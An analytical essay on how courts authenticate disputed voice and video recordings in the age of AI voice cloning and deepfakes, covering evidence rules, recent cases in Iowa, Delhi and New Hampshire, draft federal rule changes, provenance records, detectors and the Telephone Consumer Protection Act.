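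The employee has no witness who watched the manager make the call, so she relies on 901(b)(5) and asks a coworker to identify the voice. The coworker must have heard the manager speak in circumstances that connected the voice with him. The rule sets no minimum amount of listening, and the coworker may have first heard him after the date of the voicemail. Someone who spoke to him twice qualifies, as does someone who attended his meetings for ten years, and the difference affects only how much weight the jury gives the opinion.

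Rule 701 governs opinions from witnesses who are not testifying as experts. The opinion must be based on the witness's own perception, help the jury, and not depend on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge. Recognizing a colleague's voice easily meets these conditions, and "it sounded like a robot" probably does too. A witness who says that the sound frequencies reveal a synthesizer is giving expert testimony, and the judge must check the method behind it. Rule 701 therefore most easily admits opinions about AI based on ordinary perception, but experiments have found that ordinary perception is weak at recognizing AI. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study were far more accurate, but their skill came from long practice with AI-written drafts, and an opponent could argue that this is specialized knowledge.

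The manager has to object in time. He can cross-examine the coworker, deny leaving the message and call an expert. If the judge admits the voicemail, the jury may still decide it is fake.

Wexler and colleagues point out a flaw in this sequence. Under Rule 901(b), the listed kinds of evidence satisfy the requirement, so if the coworker recognizes the voice, the judge would arguably have to admit the voicemail even if the manager had reliable forensic proof that it was fake. Wexler and colleagues want to change the wording to "may satisfy", one of several reforms under discussion. Judges can also exclude such a recording under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. But that helps only an opponent who can already show the danger, and most people who face a surprising voicemail in a lawsuit have no forensic report.

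### Why a familiar voice used to be enough

Congress enacted these rules in 1975, when a disputed voice that was not the claimed speaker's was likely to be another person's. The witness might have confused the manager with his brother, or an impersonator might have left the message. People who know a voice are fairly good at ruling out these possibilities, and even strangers did fairly well in Barrington and colleagues' identity study.

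Fabricating a message was also difficult. A forger could splice together real recordings only if the victim had already spoken the necessary words, and the splices might be audible. An impersonator needed talent and a motive. A recording was therefore probably genuine even before the coworker gave an opinion, and that opinion made it more likely.

If the coworker was wrong, the jury was a useful second check. Witnesses misidentified voices for reasons that jurors could understand, such as a bad line, a brief acquaintance or a grudge, and a competent lawyer could bring these out in cross-examination. The jurors might also hear the manager testify and notice that he sounded different from the recording.

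A voice clone defeats both checks because it sounds like the manager. The coworker's opinion does little to show whether the voice is the manager's or a clone's, and cross-examination reveals nothing wrong with that opinion, since the coworker is honest and knows the manager well. Jurors who compare the voicemail with the manager's voice in court will hear a match whether the voicemail is real or a good clone. Their agreement with the coworker adds almost nothing, because both opinions rest on the same resemblance. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025), an article about national security cases, predicts that the public will not be able to identify fabricated material and that even experts will struggle.

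The only part of the old justification that still holds is that most recordings parties bring to court are presumably genuine, since fabricating one is risky and most disputes don't tempt anyone to try. If 98 voicemails in 100 are real, a court that admits them all on a coworker's word will rarely be wrong. Reported cases cannot confirm that figure, because a successful deepfake is one that nobody detects, as the Canadian litigator Emily Hazlett observes in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026).

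### A tattoo, a bedroom and a missing phone

The Iowa Supreme Court ruled on a deepfake challenge in State v. Amyda on October 9, 2026. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and identified him as the person in the video. Police could not establish the video's digital history and never recovered the device that made it.

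The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how someone had recorded them. The victim could do neither, because she had been asleep. He also cited the best-evidence rule, which generally lets a party use a copy of a recording unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic, and argued that modern AI raised that question. The trial judge admitted the video, a jury convicted him of third-degree sexual abuse, and the state's Court of Appeals and Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

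The Supreme Court held that a recording's distinctive characteristics and the surrounding circumstances can authenticate it, and that the victim's detailed testimony was enough in this case. On the best-evidence point, the defense cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged the growing risk from AI but treated the defense's argument as speculation.

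In State v. Talley (2024), a defendant argued before the Iowa Court of Appeals that judges should apply a stricter test to altered audio and video. That test comes from a 1974 federal case, United States v. McMillan, and covers matters such as whether the recorder worked, whether its operator was competent and whether anyone had changed the recording. Iowa's courts had declined to adopt it as early as 1978. The court instead asked whether a reasonable juror could find the item authentic, a bar it called "low". Under the McMillan test, the missing device might have kept the Amyda video from the jury.

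The victim's testimony was better evidence than a typical voice identification because a forger would have needed to know what her bedroom, clothes and body looked like, and what was tattooed on the defendant's hand. Few people could have known all of that, so her recognition of these details made a fabrication by a stranger very unlikely, however good the software. This reasoning does not depend on her being able to tell a real video from a fake one. Her testimony did much less to rule out a forger who had pictures of both of them, and the court did not require the prosecution to rule that out before the jury saw the video.

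A cloned voice carries no comparable details. Anyone with a short recording of the manager can produce a voicemail that his coworkers recognize as his. If the caller mentions something only the manager knew, that is better evidence than the sound of the voice. When a witness says only "that was his voice," the court can't tell whether the witness is relying on the sound or the content.

### A disputed phone call in Delhi

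In September 2026 the Delhi High Court faced a similar claim about a voice and ordered tests of the recording. BPTP Limited, a real estate firm, had submitted it, according to Thapliyal's *AI-Generated Voice Claim* (2026). BPTP had accused its opponents in a lawsuit of willfully disobeying a court order of September 3. Its lawyer alleged that one of them, Nitin Naresh, had afterwards spoken to a BPTP representative, Jai Shankar, and appeared to demand money, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026). The lawyer asked the court to listen to the recording, which is about 12 minutes long.

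Naresh, who appeared without a lawyer, denied that the call took place. He said the voice could be an AI clone of his and asked for a forensic examination. Justice Tushar Rao Gedela agreed because the accusation could have serious consequences for Naresh. The judge ordered the company's recording sealed and sent to the Central Forensic Science Laboratory in New Delhi, along with the original file and the device that had allegedly recorded it. The order gave the laboratory four weeks to report and set the next hearing for November 2, but made no finding that the call took place.

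Under the American rules, Shankar's testimony would probably have been enough to put the recording before a jury. He had allegedly taken part in the conversation, so he could testify under Rule 901(b)(1) that the recording was accurate and under Rule 901(b)(5) that the other voice was Naresh's.

The strength of such testimony depends on how the recording could have been faked. If someone made the whole recording on a computer, Shankar would have to be lying about the call, and the jury would be judging his honesty. But another person could have phoned him using a clone of Naresh's voice. Shankar would then be telling the truth as he understood it, and his identification of the voice would prove very little.

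The laboratory's tests are also better at detecting some fakes than others. The judge asked it to determine the recording's hash value, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching codes show that the copy in court is identical to the file on the device, but not that the file records a real conversation with Naresh. Examining the device might reveal that someone had imported or edited the file, but if Shankar had honestly recorded a call from an impostor using a clone of Naresh's voice, nothing on the device would look wrong. The laboratory would then have to find traces of synthesis in the voice itself. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (July 2026) reported that deepfakes were evading detection tools that Hany Farid had created. Call records may be more useful here than any analysis of sound, since they could show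 whether Naresh's phone had connected to Shankar's for 12 minutes.

The same court doesn't always treat a laboratory's answer as sufficient. In May 2026 the Delhi High Court (2026) told the trial judge in a different case to listen to the recording before framing charges. The judge had relied on memos identifying the recorded voices and on a laboratory report that supported them. Listening is a sensible way to find out what the speakers said and whether it amounts to a crime, but it would add little to the laboratory's view of who was speaking. In August 2026, as RawLaw reports, the court upheld the conviction in a rape and extortion case even though no expert had compared the voice on the recordings with the defendant's.

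### Proving that a recording is fake

In the cases so far, the party offering the recording has claimed that it was genuine. Sometimes a party must instead prove that a recording is fake, and in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that a lay opinion cannot come close to meeting.

Many people believed a fake recording of Eric Eiswert, a Maryland high-school principal. Police and prosecutors later concluded that the school's former athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made it with AI software. According to AP's *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail*, Darien accepted a plea deal for disrupting school operations, a misdemeanor. It was an Alford plea, in which a defendant acknowledges the evidence without admitting guilt, so no jury had to decide whether the recording was fake. The original charges, which included theft and retaliating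 against a witness, suggest a motive that someone who heard only the recording could not have known about.

In a Pennsylvania case, a police officer made the opposite mistake by judging a genuine video to be fake, or at least he went far beyond the evidence. In 2021 prosecutors accused Raffaela Spone of making deepfakes of girls on her daughter's cheerleading team, including a video of one of them vaping. Investigators did not have the original video, only a cellphone recording of it playing on what looked like a laptop, according to the Daily Dot. Asked how the police knew the video had been manipulated, the officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Prominent makers of deepfakes disputed his conclusion, and prosecutors backed away from it. Filming a screen can blur a picture and distort its motion, which may make a genuine video look fake. It also loses any evidence of the video's history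 that the original file contained.

Judges have also relied on their own eyes to identify fakes, and one was apparently right. In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, dismissed a civil case, Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, after determining that a videotaped witness was a deepfake. The judge also recommended sanctions for the plaintiffs, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). Mach reports that the court became suspicious partly because the people in the videos showed little expression as they spoke. The case is limited evidence that judges can detect deepfakes, because the fake was poor and a judge who unknowingly admitted a good one would have no reason to write a ruling about it.

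New Hampshire has held a criminal trial under a law against deepfakes. Since January 2025, the state has made it a felony to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, defame or otherwise harm them. The Laconia Daily Sun reports that the first person charged was Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old known for motorcycle stunts. A police officer, John Skehan, had questioned Cole in February 2025 while wearing a body camera. Cole allegedly altered Skehan's voice in the footage to make him seem to say, "you are obviously the best at what you do", and posted it.

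A jury acquitted the internet personality Cole of felony deepfake charges in September 2026 (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, links the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated when it is almost indistinguishable from reality.

The facts of the case fit that interpretation badly. The police had the original body-camera footage, so the prosecution could prove the alteration by playing both versions, and nobody needed to recognize an artificial voice. The prosecution also did not have to prove that Cole used AI, because the law covers any digital alteration that makes people appear to say something they never said. Before trial, Cole's lawyer contested the case on different grounds, arguing that the video was satire or parody, which the state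 and federal constitutions protect. Jurors could have been certain that the officer's words were fake and still have acquitted Cole because they saw the video as a joke or doubted that Cole meant any harm.

A jury in the same county had already done something similar. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden robocall, admitted in court that he had paid a magician to create it. According to CBS News, he testified that he wanted to warn the country about AI, and the jury acquitted him in June 2025. An acquittal in a deepfake case is therefore poor evidence that the prosecution failed to prove the recording was fake.

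Cole's case shows that an alteration is easy to prove when the original is available for comparison. Spone's prosecutors had no original, and there is usually none for a voice clone, because the software generates words that the person never recorded. Without an original, the prosecution must rely on the supposed speaker's denial, forensic analysis, or finding the person who made the clone and the software they used.

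### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. The claim requires no skill or software, and it becomes more plausible as fakes improve and the public hears more about them.

Jurors may be receptive to a claim that a genuine recording is fake, since people in experiments often mistook genuine recordings for fakes. A defendant could also cite CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), in which Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. That would misuse a base rate. Farid's estimate concerns material that spreads online, often because it is startling, so it is weak evidence about a voicemail that an employee saved on her phone.

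Hazlett told Mach that most of the Canadian deepfake cases so far have been criminal ones in which the defense attacked credible evidence as fabricated. The Canada Evidence Act helps the prosecution in such disputes, because courts presume that an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Another litigator, Kelly Friedman, objects that many deepfakes could easily meet this standard, because a working phone stores a fake as faithfully as a real photograph. Friedman is right that the presumption concerns storage and not origin, so it is almost useless against the claim that a file was false from the start, though it does help against the claim that someone changed the file later.

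Courts in Iowa and Delhi responded differently to unsupported claims that a recording might be fake. In Iowa, Amyda's lawyer cited the existence of deepfakes, but the court wanted evidence about the particular video. In Delhi, Naresh had no such evidence either, but the judge had the recording examined before deciding. The responses differed partly because Naresh denied a specific event, at a specific time, with a named person, which gave the court something to check, while the argument in Amyda would apply equally to any video. The Delhi court also had more to examine because the recording device was apparently available, whereas police in Iowa had never found the one used there.

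If courts accepted the general argument, any defendant could keep out any recording by mentioning AI. That would do the most harm to people whose only proof is a single genuine recording, like the victim in Amyda. Requiring evidence about the particular recording prevents this, but it makes things harder for people who have been framed with a fake. They may never have had access to the original file or the device, and may know only that they didn't say the words. A criminal defendant who wants to tell the jury so must give up the right to remain silent and face cross-examination, including on matters unrelated to the recording.

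How difficult this is for the opponent depends on what courts count as evidence. If courts require a forensic report, opponents will often fail because they can't afford one. If ordinary facts also count, an opponent can raise a real question without an expert or a witness who judges the recording by ear. Such facts might be that the opponent was elsewhere at the time, that a rival had a motive and the software, or that the proponent deleted the original without explanation. The Iowa Supreme Court did not have to decide how much of this would be enough, because the defense had offered nothing about the video itself.

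## What should courts require beyond a witness's word?

The Iowa Supreme Court did not decide how much an opponent must show before a judge examines a recording more closely, or what the proponent must then prove. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the American federal rules, has a working draft of Rule 901(c) that addresses both questions for material that a party says AI fabricated. In May 2026, the committee's chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, set out the draft's text and explained why the committee had not adopted it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

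### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

If an employee offers a threatening voicemail as evidence and her manager denies leaving it, under the draft he cannot force an inquiry merely by calling it a deepfake. He must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", the same low standard that she must meet today to get the voicemail admitted. If a reasonable person could find from his evidence that generative AI produced some or all of the message, she must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic before the jury can hear it.

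The manager would have to give notice before trial, though a judge could excuse him if he discovered the problem later. The draft also covers items that normally need no authenticating witness, such as newspapers.

Once the manager has made his showing, a coworker who recognizes his voice will usually not be enough. According to the committee's draft note, a person with knowledge "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake. In the listening experiments, people were only about 1.2 times as likely to recognize a voice when it was real as when it was a clone. At that ratio, a witness's recognition can lift a recording past 50% only if the judge already thought it at least 45% likely to be genuine. The figure comes mostly from people judging strangers, and a close colleague may do somewhat better.

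The draft note deals less well with the manager's side. Suppose another coworker testifies that the voicemail "sounded like AI". A lawyer could argue that if a lay opinion can support a finding that the voice is the manager's, it can also support a finding that a machine made it. If that argument succeeded, a friend's firm opinion would be enough to get the manager his inquiry. With the ratio of 1.9 from the cloning experiment, this testimony would raise a 2% probability of fabrication to less than 4%. A judge should want more, but the note only rules out "a broad claim of 'deepfake'" and does not mention opinions based on listening.

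The manager's own denial is a harder case. He knows whether he left the message, so he doesn't have to judge by the sound. But his denial doesn't show how the voicemail was made, and the draft applies only to fabrication by generative AI. If an impersonator left the voicemail, or someone spliced it together from old recordings, the employee would still have to meet only the old, low standard. The manager may not know how it was made. The committee wants advice on whether the rule should cover all AI, but even that broader rule would not cover an impersonator.

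The restriction could have mattered in a Texas case. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential informant who gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce a federal indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, so even a defendant who could prove the material was false might not have met the draft's requirement.

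The draft does not directly address the liar's dividend, which the committee believes judges can already control. The note cites United States v. Peterson (2019), in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In Lee v. City of Troy (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defendant after the defense lawyer had argued, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". These powers work against lawyers who raise doubts openly, but not against the doubts of a juror who arrives at court already believing that half of all recordings are fake.

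### Why the committee is waiting

The proposal that started this process came from Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who teaches at Duke, and Maura Grossman, who teaches at the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School. The committee heard from panelists about it and other changes in April 2024 and preferred to wait. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that Grimm agreed with moving carefully but thought some change was necessary because so many people could now produce convincing fakes.

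The committee then wrote its own version. In 2025 it decided not to publish it for comment but to keep it for quick use if problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In May 2026 the committee again declined to advance it. Furman's reason is that courts have rarely had to deal with deepfakes, despite extensive commentary. The committee also relied on a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, in which only fifteen judges reported having dealt with deepfake issues. That is 1.6% of the 931 judges surveyed, according to the total in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026).

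The survey is good evidence that parties rarely raise the issue in federal court. It is much weaker evidence of how many fakes courts admit, because judges can report only the ones that somebody noticed or alleged. Brinsa writes, for example, that the docket of the dismissed Texas case contains no ruling on authenticity, and that the committee learned of the fabrication because one judge mentioned it in a survey answer. The survey also covered only federal judges. State courts hear most American disputes over families, tenancies and threatening messages, in which a party may have no lawyer and the main exhibit may be a file on a phone.

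Fifteen reports from 931 judges show that fakes are not yet overwhelming the courts, and a rule has drawbacks even when fakes are rare. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the same survey that an unsupported "deepfake" objection fails in most federal courtrooms. Most judges therefore seem to apply the draft's opening requirement already. The draft would add a heavier burden on the proponent after a serious challenge. Many judges nonetheless see a need for guidance, according to Legaltech Monitor's *As deepfake evidence spreads rulemaking efforts stay stuck in development* (2026).

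The committee plans to keep the text ready so that it can act "without delay" if it decides that the existing rules are inadequate, but that timing is optimistic. An unrelated amendment to Rule 609, on the use of a witness's past convictions, shows the usual pace. The committee's parent body approved it for public comment in June 2025, and eleven months later the committee was only recommending final approval, with the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress still to come. Nobody has yet published draft Rule 901(c) for comment, so the rule would probably come well over a year after a sudden run of deepfakes.

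For its autumn meeting, the committee invited technology experts and lawyers to advise on whether an amendment was necessary "now, in the future, or at all". OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is genuine, IBTimes UK reported on October 16. Their warning did not produce a rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project amid worries about burdening litigators and disagreement about how to define AI.

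### The argument that present rules suffice

A 2026 article in the George Washington Law Review argues that adversarial testing in context can cope with deepfakes, as it did with photographs. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, similarly thinks that American evidence rules are mostly adequate and already let courts deter and detect forgeries, including those made with AI (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

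The comparison with photographs deserves weight because people have always been able to retouch or stage a photograph, and jurors were never trained to notice. Courts relied on a witness to swear that the picture matched the scene, rather than on jurors' ability to spot a fake, and the other side could ask who had taken it and whether anything was missing. According to Hany Farid in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), judges often demanded negatives or scrutinized timestamps when photographs and video were new.

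Experiments on lay judgment do little to weaken this argument, because participants hear a clip and must classify it with no other information. In a lawsuit, the parties can demand the phone, question the person who recorded the call and find out where everyone was that day. A forged recording has to fit all of this evidence. The cases in the previous section mostly support the argument. Police traced the fake recording of the Maryland principal to a colleague with a motive, and the New Hampshire prosecutors had the original footage.

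However, the testing that worked for photographs depended on having something to compare them with, usually a witness who had seen the scene and, for many years, a negative. The coworker who identifies the manager's voice was not there when he supposedly left the message, and a voice clone has no original to demand.

Adversarial testing also requires an adversary with the time and money to do it. The Texas informant's material led to an indictment by a grand jury, which hears only from the prosecution. Evidence also goes untested by an opponent when a judge issues an emergency protective order after hearing one side, and it is only partly tested when a defendant accepts a plea deal because the recording sounds damning. Delfino (2025), in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, raises the related worry that disputes over deepfakes will widen the gap between litigants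 who can afford to fight them and those who can't.

The evidence that courts have coped is also incomplete, like the judges' survey, because nobody counts the forgeries that succeeded. The same is true for photographs. The present rules work best when both sides have lawyers, the parties can examine each other's devices, and the disputed event left other traces. In such cases, draft Rule 901(c) would probably change few outcomes, because a careful proponent would already have gathered the proof it requires.

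### Rival proposals

Grimm and Grossman would also start by asking the opponent for evidence from which a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the item. Unlike the committee, they would then require the proponent to show that the item's probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger, according to the wording quoted in NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025). *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) pairs this rule with another for evidence that a party admits is AI-generated.

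That test would be difficult to apply to the voicemail. If the manager really made the threat, the recording has great probative value, and if he did not, it has none. The judge must therefore estimate how likely the recording is to be genuine before weighing its value. A judge who thought it 40% likely might still admit it because it matters so much to the case, but would have to exclude it under the committee's draft. The balancing test makes it easier to admit a crucial recording that nobody can fully verify, such as a victim's only proof, but gives less protection to someone whom a forger has framed.

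Wexler and colleagues propose the smallest change, "may satisfy" wording that would let a judge exclude a recording even if somebody recognized the voice. It needs no definition of AI, so it would work equally well against a splice or an impersonator. But it would give judges no guidance on when recognition is not enough, and most opponents would still lack the forensic proof that would give a judge reason to exclude a recording. The amendment could be combined with the committee's draft, whose note has a similar effect, but only for challenged items.

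Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, whose experiment found lawyers and judges no better than anyone else at spotting fakes, want a lower threshold for opening an inquiry. The burden this creates depends on how often people object to genuine recordings. Suppose that 1,000 voicemails come before courts and 20 are fake, that the supposed speaker denies all 20, and that one speaker in ten falsely denies a genuine one. Courts then face 118 denials, 98 of them false. These figures are invented, but as long as most recordings are genuine, most inquiries will concern genuine ones. A low threshold makes sense if an inquiry means asking for the phone and the call records. If it means hiring an expert, the expense falls mostly on honest proponents, some of whom will give up.

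Delfino proposes that judges, not juries, decide whether a disputed recording is authentic. A judge can order tests, read material that the jury may not see, and give written reasons that an appeals court can review. Jurors would also not have to disregard a fake confession after hearing it. The committee's draft already goes partway by requiring the judge to find a seriously challenged item authentic before the jury hears it, though the jury could still disagree.

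The experiments give a reason for judges to decide from records and tests, but not by ear. A judge's unaided opinion of a voice deserves about as much weight as a juror's, and a judge deciding alone has no colleagues to point out a mistake. Delfino's proposal would also take from the jury a question that often settles the case. If the employee's claim rests mainly on the voicemail, a judge who finds it authentic has nearly decided that the manager made the threat.

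Courts could also warn juries, as some American judges do about eyewitnesses, that an honest and confident person can be wrong. A bare warning that recordings can be faked would probably only make jurors more suspicious, but an instruction about the testimony would avoid some of this. The judge could explain that someone who knows a voice well may be unable to tell it from a clone, that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that the same caution applies to a witness who thinks a voice sounded artificial. If the instruction worked, jurors would give less weight to what either side's witnesses judged by ear and look for other evidence. Researchers could easily test this with mock juries before any court adopted the instruction.

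The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federal judiciary, published guidance for judges on digital media evidence on October 20, 2026, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). It contains checklists for "acknowledged", "unacknowledged" and "indirect" AI evidence. American judges have similar guidance in two bench cards, short reference sheets from a joint project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. Thomson Reuters gives accident reconstruction videos as an example of acknowledged AI evidence, and fabricated receipts and deepfake videos as examples of unacknowledged AI evidence.

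Guidance is quicker to revise than a rule, which helps when the technology changes every few months. A checklist might also prompt a judge to ask for the original file when neither party thought of it. But it does not change the standard of proof. Under the present rules, an American judge who followed every item on a bench card and ended up 60% sure that a voicemail was fake would ordinarily still have to let the jury hear it if a coworker recognized the voice.

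### Records of where a file came from

Whichever rule applies, the employee needs evidence beyond her coworker's opinion. The easiest to get is often a record that somebody else keeps. A phone company's log can show whether the manager's number called hers at the right minute, and the voicemail system may hold its own copy of the message. This evidence does not depend on how the voice sounds, so better cloning software does not weaken it. However, a caller can disguise a number, and even if the manager did call, the log does not show what he said.

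Some companies are trying to build such records into the file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is developing content credentials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographic signature to the file, along with information about how the file was made. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has been changed in a way the record does not account for.

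A valid credential would be strong evidence that a file came from a particular device or program and that nobody had secretly edited it since. It would not prove that the sound entering the microphone was human. If a scammer calls the employee with a clone of the manager's voice and the employee's phone signs the recording, the signature will be valid even though the voice is fake. A missing credential proves even less at present, because most recordings never had one. Courts that began to expect credentials would favor people with newer phones and companies with good archives. Brinsa makes this point about records generally, writing that if a file can't be authenticated on its own, "whoever holds its history wins".

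In Government Technology, Farid suggests collecting records from the companies that generate fakes. A company could store a hash, or fingerprint, of each image it generates, along with when it was created and by whom. A court could then ask OpenAI or Midjourney whether a disputed image was one of theirs. The same could be done for cloned voices.

A match in a company's archive of generated files would almost prove that a recording is fake, since a genuine one would have no reason to be there. Finding no match would be only weak evidence that the recording is genuine. Shortening, compressing or re-recording a file changes its ordinary hash, so the company would need a fingerprint that tolerates such changes. Forgers could also use software that runs on their own computers and sends no data to anyone. If searching the archives found 40% of all fakes and never flagged a genuine recording, a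 search with no match would lower a 50% probability of fabrication only to about 38%.

Tracing a fake back through the people who handled it is even harder. According to Axios, Joseph Pochron, a digital investigator at the firm Nardello & Co., said in 2025 that the technology for tracking a deepfake's chain of custody was not yet good enough.

### Forensic voice comparison

Courts have long used experts to compare voices. The expert measures features of the speech in the disputed recording and in known recordings of the suspect, and asks how much better they match than recordings of two different people would. Modern software can express the answer as a likelihood ratio. This is much better than a coworker's opinion for deciding whether the caller was the manager or another man. In 2022, Nabanita Basu, Geoffrey Morrison and colleagues compared such a system with lay listeners on recordings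 that reflected the conditions of a real case, and the system did better.

Many automatic comparison systems work from a compact description of the voice, much like the one that cloning software uses. A good clone of the manager's voice should therefore match the manager on the features that the expert measures.

In the earlier example of a disputed voicemail, the starting probabilities were 50% for the man and 25% each for an impostor and a clone. Suppose an expert reports a match that is 1,000 times as probable if the man spoke as if another person did, but just as probable if the voice is a good clone. This almost eliminates the impostor and raises the man to 67% and the clone to 33%, which is hardly different from the 68% and 28% that followed from a coworker's recognizing the voice. The court would gain little by paying for the expert, because the coworker's recognition had already nearly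 excluded an impostor.

A mismatch would be more useful than a match. If the software found that the voicemail did not fit the manager's voice, that would be evidence that he did not leave it, whether the voice came from another person or a machine. Poor phone lines, illness and shouting can also cause a mismatch, so the expert should have tested the method on recordings with the same problems.

### Automatic deepfake detectors

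Software that looks for traces of synthesis addresses whether a voice is synthetic, which voice comparison leaves open. It can use patterns that people do not notice, as GPTZero did with the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games, but it may work less well on voices. The software that did well in Mai and colleagues' experiment had trained on the same voices it was judging, whereas a court rarely knows which system made the voice it is hearing.

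Suppose a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of genuine voices. When it reports a fake, the likelihood ratio is 18, which would raise a 10% probability of fabrication to 67%. No published lay judgment of a voice comes near that ratio. Now suppose the clone came from a newer system and reached the court as a compressed phone recording, and that under these conditions the detector catches 50% of clones and flags 20% of genuine voices. The ratio is then 2.5, and the 10% rises to about 22%, little more than it would after a witness said the voice sounded like AI. The detector's report might look the same in both cases.

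A verdict of "genuine" loses just as much value when a detector's error rates are poor. With the good rates, it cuts the odds that a clip is fake to about a tenth of their earlier value, but with the poor rates only to about five-eighths. Forgers can also run a detector themselves and keep generating clips until one passes, and the verdict on that clip then proves nothing.

A party can mislead a court without altering a recording by choosing which detector's result to present. If ten detectors each flag 5% of genuine voices as fake and err independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will flag a given genuine voicemail. A manager who tries all ten and shows the judge only a result that flagged the voicemail would appear to have the evidence of fabrication required under draft Rule 901(c). Judges should therefore ask which tools a party tried and what result each gave.

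Detectors are AI, so the committee's other unfinished project, draft Rule 707, applies to them. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The version in Furman's report would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produces reliable results, and would accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances. The note tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether someone can reproduce its output. These are sensible questions to ask about a detector. If the exhibit were a voicemail, for example, a company's claim of high accuracy on clean studio recordings would fail the first test.

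The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment and received more than 70 written responses. Some commentators saw no present problem, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee revised the text in May 2026 but did not publish it again. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents the defense side in civil litigation, wants the discussion to go beyond admissibility. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* includes the question of whether the other side can meaningfully test AI results at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

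Without Rule 707, an ordinary witness may be able to bring a detector's result into court. Bellin thinks the rules handle forgery well but sees a gap here, because no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The coworker could likewise testify that she uploaded the voicemail to a website, which rated it 96% likely to be AI. Bellin looks for a solution in hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. Furman's committee considers hearsay a poor fit, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, which is impossible with a program.

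## How is it proved that a phone caller was a machine?

People who sue over automated phone calls usually have only a voicemail or their memory of a voice that seemed wrong, not a report from a detection tool. In the United States, such evidence can be enough to start a lawsuit, because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The person who answered is often the only one outside the company who heard the voice.

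### What the Act covers

The Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, requires a caller to get a person's prior express consent before calling their cellphone with such a voice, except in an emergency. A similar rule protects home lines. The person called can sue for their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly.

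Duane Morris' *Nevada Federal Court Certifies A $3 Million Dollar TCPA Class Action* (2026) describes a suit against a Nevada realtor named Gaitan, who left prerecorded voicemails for homeowners and had no record of their consent. Gaitan's campaign made 1,983 calls to 983 cellphone numbers in two days. In March 2026 a judge let one recipient, Garvey, sue on behalf of all the recipients. At $1,500 a call, the claim is worth up to $2,974,500.

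Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded". In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that such voices are artificial because "a person is not speaking". On that reasoning, an AI-generated voice is artificial however human it sounds. The agency refused to exempt technology that companies present as the equivalent of a live agent. It also applied to AI its earlier ruling on soundboards, which let a live worker answer a customer by choosing recorded clips to play.

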